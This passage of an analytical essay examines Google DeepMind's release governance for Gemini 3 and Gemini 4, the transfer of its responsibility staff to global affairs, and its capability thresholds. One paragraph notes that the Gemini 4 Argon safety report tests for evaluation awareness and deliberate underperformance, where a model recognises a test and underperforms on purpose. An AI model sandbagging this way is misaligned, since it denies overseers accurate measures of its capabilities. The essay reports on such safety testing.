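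In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google stopped using the term "assurance evaluations". It reported the child safety results under human red teaming, which it credited to specialists "who sit outside of the model development team". Google probably included the assurance tests in this category, since these specialists, like the assurance testers, gave developers only high-level findings. They looked for more kinds of problem than they had with 2.5 Pro and found no egregious ones. They were not necessarily independent of Google, and the card does not say who employed them.

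They may not have belonged to ReDI either. In the *Progress Report*, Google said that a Content Adversarial Red Team did its red teaming, completing more than 350 exercises in 2025, and that a Novel AI Testing team tested new kinds of system. It did not say that either team was part of ReDI. The evidence that ReDI ran Gemini's arm's-length tests is therefore weaker for Gemini 3 than it was in 2024, when the company was hiring someone to run them.

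The frontier results contain more numbers but have a similar gap. On a set of 12 hard hacking challenges, the final Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, although 3 Pro failed all 13 challenges in a newer set. Google found 3.1 Pro more capable than 3 Pro. All three crossed the alert threshold, but Google judged that none reached the CCL, which requires a model to cut the cost of a serious cyberattack by roughly 90% or more. Google did not explain what test result would have led it to conclude that a model had reached the CCL.

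Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a machine learning research test where a good human solution scores 1, but it remained below the alert threshold. The Gemini Team had explained, for 2.5 Pro, that it set this threshold above human performance because the tasks were short and needed little context, which makes them unusually easy for AI. That reasoning is sensible, but readers can't tell how close the model came without knowing the threshold.

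### Who approves a release?

Google's account of who makes the final decision changed several times in less than a year. In the April and May 2025 cards, Google wrote that the RSC "made release decisions". The June technical report used the weaker verb "informs". In November, the Gemini 3 Pro card referred only to "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release, without naming the council. In the February 2026 *Progress Report*, Google wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Other forums and expert reviewers handle applications built on the models.

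The wording in the two early cards may have been imprecise. In 2023 the company told the British government that the RSC made recommendations, which is consistent with the June report and with a separate forum making the final decision. Or the RSC may have approved releases in early 2025 and later lost that power, or the forum may consist of mostly the same people. None of these documents explains how the two bodies relate. Google DeepMind's website still described the RSC in March 2026, which suggests that the council still existed, but the company does not always keep that page up to date.

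The answer matters because ReDI's influence depends on who reads its work. If the forum acts on the RSC's advice, ReDI's assessments still reach the people who approve a model, though indirectly. If the forum has taken over the council's job, ReDI may have had to persuade a different group. Google did not name the forum's members or say what evidence they receive.

The *Progress Report* also introduced the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises Alphabet's board and Google's management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including safety and security priorities, international standards and how to spread the benefits. Google presents it as a complement to the launch forums, so it probably has no role in approving individual models.

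The new council has a similar name to the AGI Safety Council, the internal Google DeepMind body for which ReDI was hiring a manager in 2024, but its members include company directors and it considers benefits as well as dangers. Google did not say whether it had replaced the older council with the new one, or whether ReDI would prepare the new council's analyses too.

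## The move to global affairs and the Gemini 4 launch, 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would hand over the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

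Kavukcuoglu knew DeepMind's review process well, having co-written the 2022 account of how it handled AlphaFold. But his new job put one executive in charge of both building Gemini and turning it into a product, when Google wanted both done faster. Pichai wrote that the company had to "accelerate all this work". Neither he nor Hassabis mentioned the laboratory's responsibility staff. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) traced the upheaval to the problems named in the headline.

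### The planned transfer

Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move about 90 AI responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to the Shopifreaks newsletter item *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google planned the move for early September, as part of a broader effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of the company.

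The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Members feared losing their independence and seeing less of what Gemini's developers were doing, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of Woo's report by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech. They thought that without that access they might not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES added that some worried about missing cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, and Google refused.

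Google denied that the move would harm its safety work. It said that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The transfer was planned for early September, but Google does not appear to have announced that it is complete.

### Was this ReDI?

None of these accounts identifies the group as ReDI, and Google did not use the name in its reply, so ReDI's inclusion among the staff due to move is an inference.

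The two groups' duties overlap a good deal. In 2024 ReDI was hiring someone to run the tests that inform release decisions, and someone to write policies on persuasion, social intelligence and personalisation, which is close to studying how chatbots affect their users. ReDI had also assessed AlphaFold 3, where biological weapons were a central concern. King, who co-chairs the council that ReDI served, is Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, so "AI responsibility" would be a natural name for King's staff.

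The match is not exact, because ReDI left some of the more extreme risks to other teams in 2024, and Google referred to responsibility "teams", in the plural, in its reply. The 90 people may therefore have included ReDI and other groups, such as the Responsible AI staff who came from Google Research in 2024. That seems more likely than the press giving ReDI a new name. Some of ReDI may also have stayed behind, such as the staff who supported the AGI Safety Council.

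### What reviewers gain and lose by moving away

The best argument for the move is that reviewers who stayed in DeepMind would have worked under the executive whose launches they might need to delay. In global affairs, their boss would have less reason to care whether a model came out in September or November, and would have to deal with governments after a bad release. Sixty British parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety documents, and the people who answer such letters have good reason to want the next set on time.

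However, ReDI may already have had some of this protection, since it probably reported to the chief operating officer. Ibrahim left that post earlier in 2026, so it is harder to know how much protection remained by August.

The staff's worry about access concerns what testers know about the model. Arm's-length testing requires hiding the test from developers, but testers can still learn about the model, and they will usually write better tests if they know how it was trained and what it is for. Suppose the developers plan to let Gemini remember a user's conversations for months. A researcher who hears about this early can recruit volunteers and study whether they become more dependent on the chatbot. There would be no time for such a study if the researcher first saw the feature in a finished model two weeks before launch.

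Google itself made this argument in April 2024, when it moved Responsible AI staff into DeepMind and Pichai gave closeness to model building as the reason. In defending the new plan, the company instead cited closeness between responsibility teams. The two aims are compatible if staff in global affairs keep their access to developers, but Google has not explained how they would.

Global affairs staff also argue with legislators about what AI companies should have to do, and the responsibility team's research could help the other side. A finding that chatbots make some lonely people lonelier would help anyone who wanted to regulate chatbots, so a manager responsible for lobbying might prefer to narrow the study or keep it internal. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A product manager might be tempted to do the same, but could at least respond to the finding by changing the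 product.

But global affairs does more than lobby. In January 2024 it included the trust and safety team, which does its own testing. If it still did in 2026, the people from DeepMind would be joining colleagues who did similar work, and Google's talk of bringing teams together would have some basis.

The refusal to let staff transfer is harder to defend. Google may have wanted to keep the team together, since a testing team is of little use in any division without its specialists. But letting a few of them join research teams would have been an easy way to keep some knowledge of these risks close to the developers. Staff who wanted to stay in DeepMind may now leave Google.

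The move's effect on ReDI's work will depend mostly on practical arrangements. The team may be better placed than before if it can test unfinished models and take its objections to the people who approve launches. If it instead receives each model shortly before release and sends its results to a policy manager, it will have lost most of its influence, regardless of its formal independence.

### Gemini 4 Argon

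Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, about four weeks after the planned transfer. Hassabis had mentioned Gemini 4 to employees on 5 August, so development began before the staff were due to move, and some testing probably did too. The launch is therefore weak evidence about how the new arrangement works.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence. At first, only selected cyber defenders could use it, through the Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they had access without the usual guardrails. A model that refuses to discuss security flaws is little help to someone trying to fix them. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Without the guardrails, safety at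 this stage depended heavily on how well Google chose the defenders.

Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, and announced this in a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Two hours later it published a companion post on safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Anca Dragan had co-written the 2024 account of the AGI Safety & Alignment team, and Raluca Ada Popa is a computer security researcher. Both are technical specialists, and neither is a listed co-chair of the RSC. Google may have chosen them more because security was central to this launch than because of the reorganisation.

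Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with seven for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Google assessed Argon against the CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the report includes a section on independent external testing for each. The weapons assessment also covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", in which a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Hiding the prompts from developers does not help an outside reviewer if the model can tell that it is being tested.

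Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. Some parts of the process were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. This suggests that Argon was below the first CCL for AI research, which a model reaches when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

The headings of the report's chapters on safeguards and misuse do not mention the RSC, ReDI or assurance evaluations. This means little by itself, because headings in technical reports rarely name the people who did the work.

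### Capability levels and the decision to release

The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Under the 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the CCL for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber CCL has a similar definition for high-impact attacks. It contains no number that outsiders could dispute, unlike the 90% standard Google applied to earlier Gemini models.

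The April version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. The tier covers weapons and some kinds of misalignment, but not cyberattacks.

Google can still sell a model that reaches a CCL. It first adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities. Staff then test the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. For a model at a CCL, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. The safety case must be accepted before Google releases the model outside the company.

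One factor in that decision is what other companies have already released. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own model adds little danger. The company used similar reasoning for AlphaFold 3. The argument is sound for a single release, but if every company justifies its releases by pointing to the others, the level of risk they all accept can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

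This factor could matter a great deal for Gemini 4 because the leading models are so close. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon, the successor to Argon, scored 59 on a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 and 57 for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But general ability is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and Google would also have to compare the safeguards.

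The framework leaves the final decision to "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify. A short section on governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but names no council or team. The function could be the Launch Review forum, the RSC or some other group. This uncertainty matters more after the transfer, because the people who accept the risk may work in DeepMind while the people who tested the model work in global affairs. The testers' doubts would then have to pass from one part of the company to another to reach the people making the decision.

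The same unnamed body can also allow an early release without a full assessment. Google normally tests a new frontier model against the CCLs before anyone outside the company uses it, but it may skip this for "low-risk" releases, such as to a small number of trusted testers. The Fairwind stage might qualify, though access without guardrails makes the "low-risk" label harder to justify. It is unclear whether Google used the exception for Argon.

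Even so, Argon's staged release improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The early users were a vetted group, and the public received the model and its safety documents together. The *Model cards* index on Google DeepMind's website gives 13 October, the day of general release, as the date of the latest update to Argon's card.

### The Carbon card

Google repeated the pattern with Carbon, giving Fairwind members access first. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 28 October as the company's strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. According to Franzen, Google told other customers that it would release Carbon more widely "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails. The limited stage was therefore partly a test of the safeguards. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general release on 10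 November, 13 days after the first announcement, the same interval as for Argon.

Google DeepMind did not publish Carbon's model card with the announcement. Its index still had no entry for Carbon when the company added another model's card dated 5 November, eight days after the announcement. The gap is fairly easy to excuse up to that point, because only selected defenders had access. It is unclear whether the card was ready on 10 November, when everyone else got the model.
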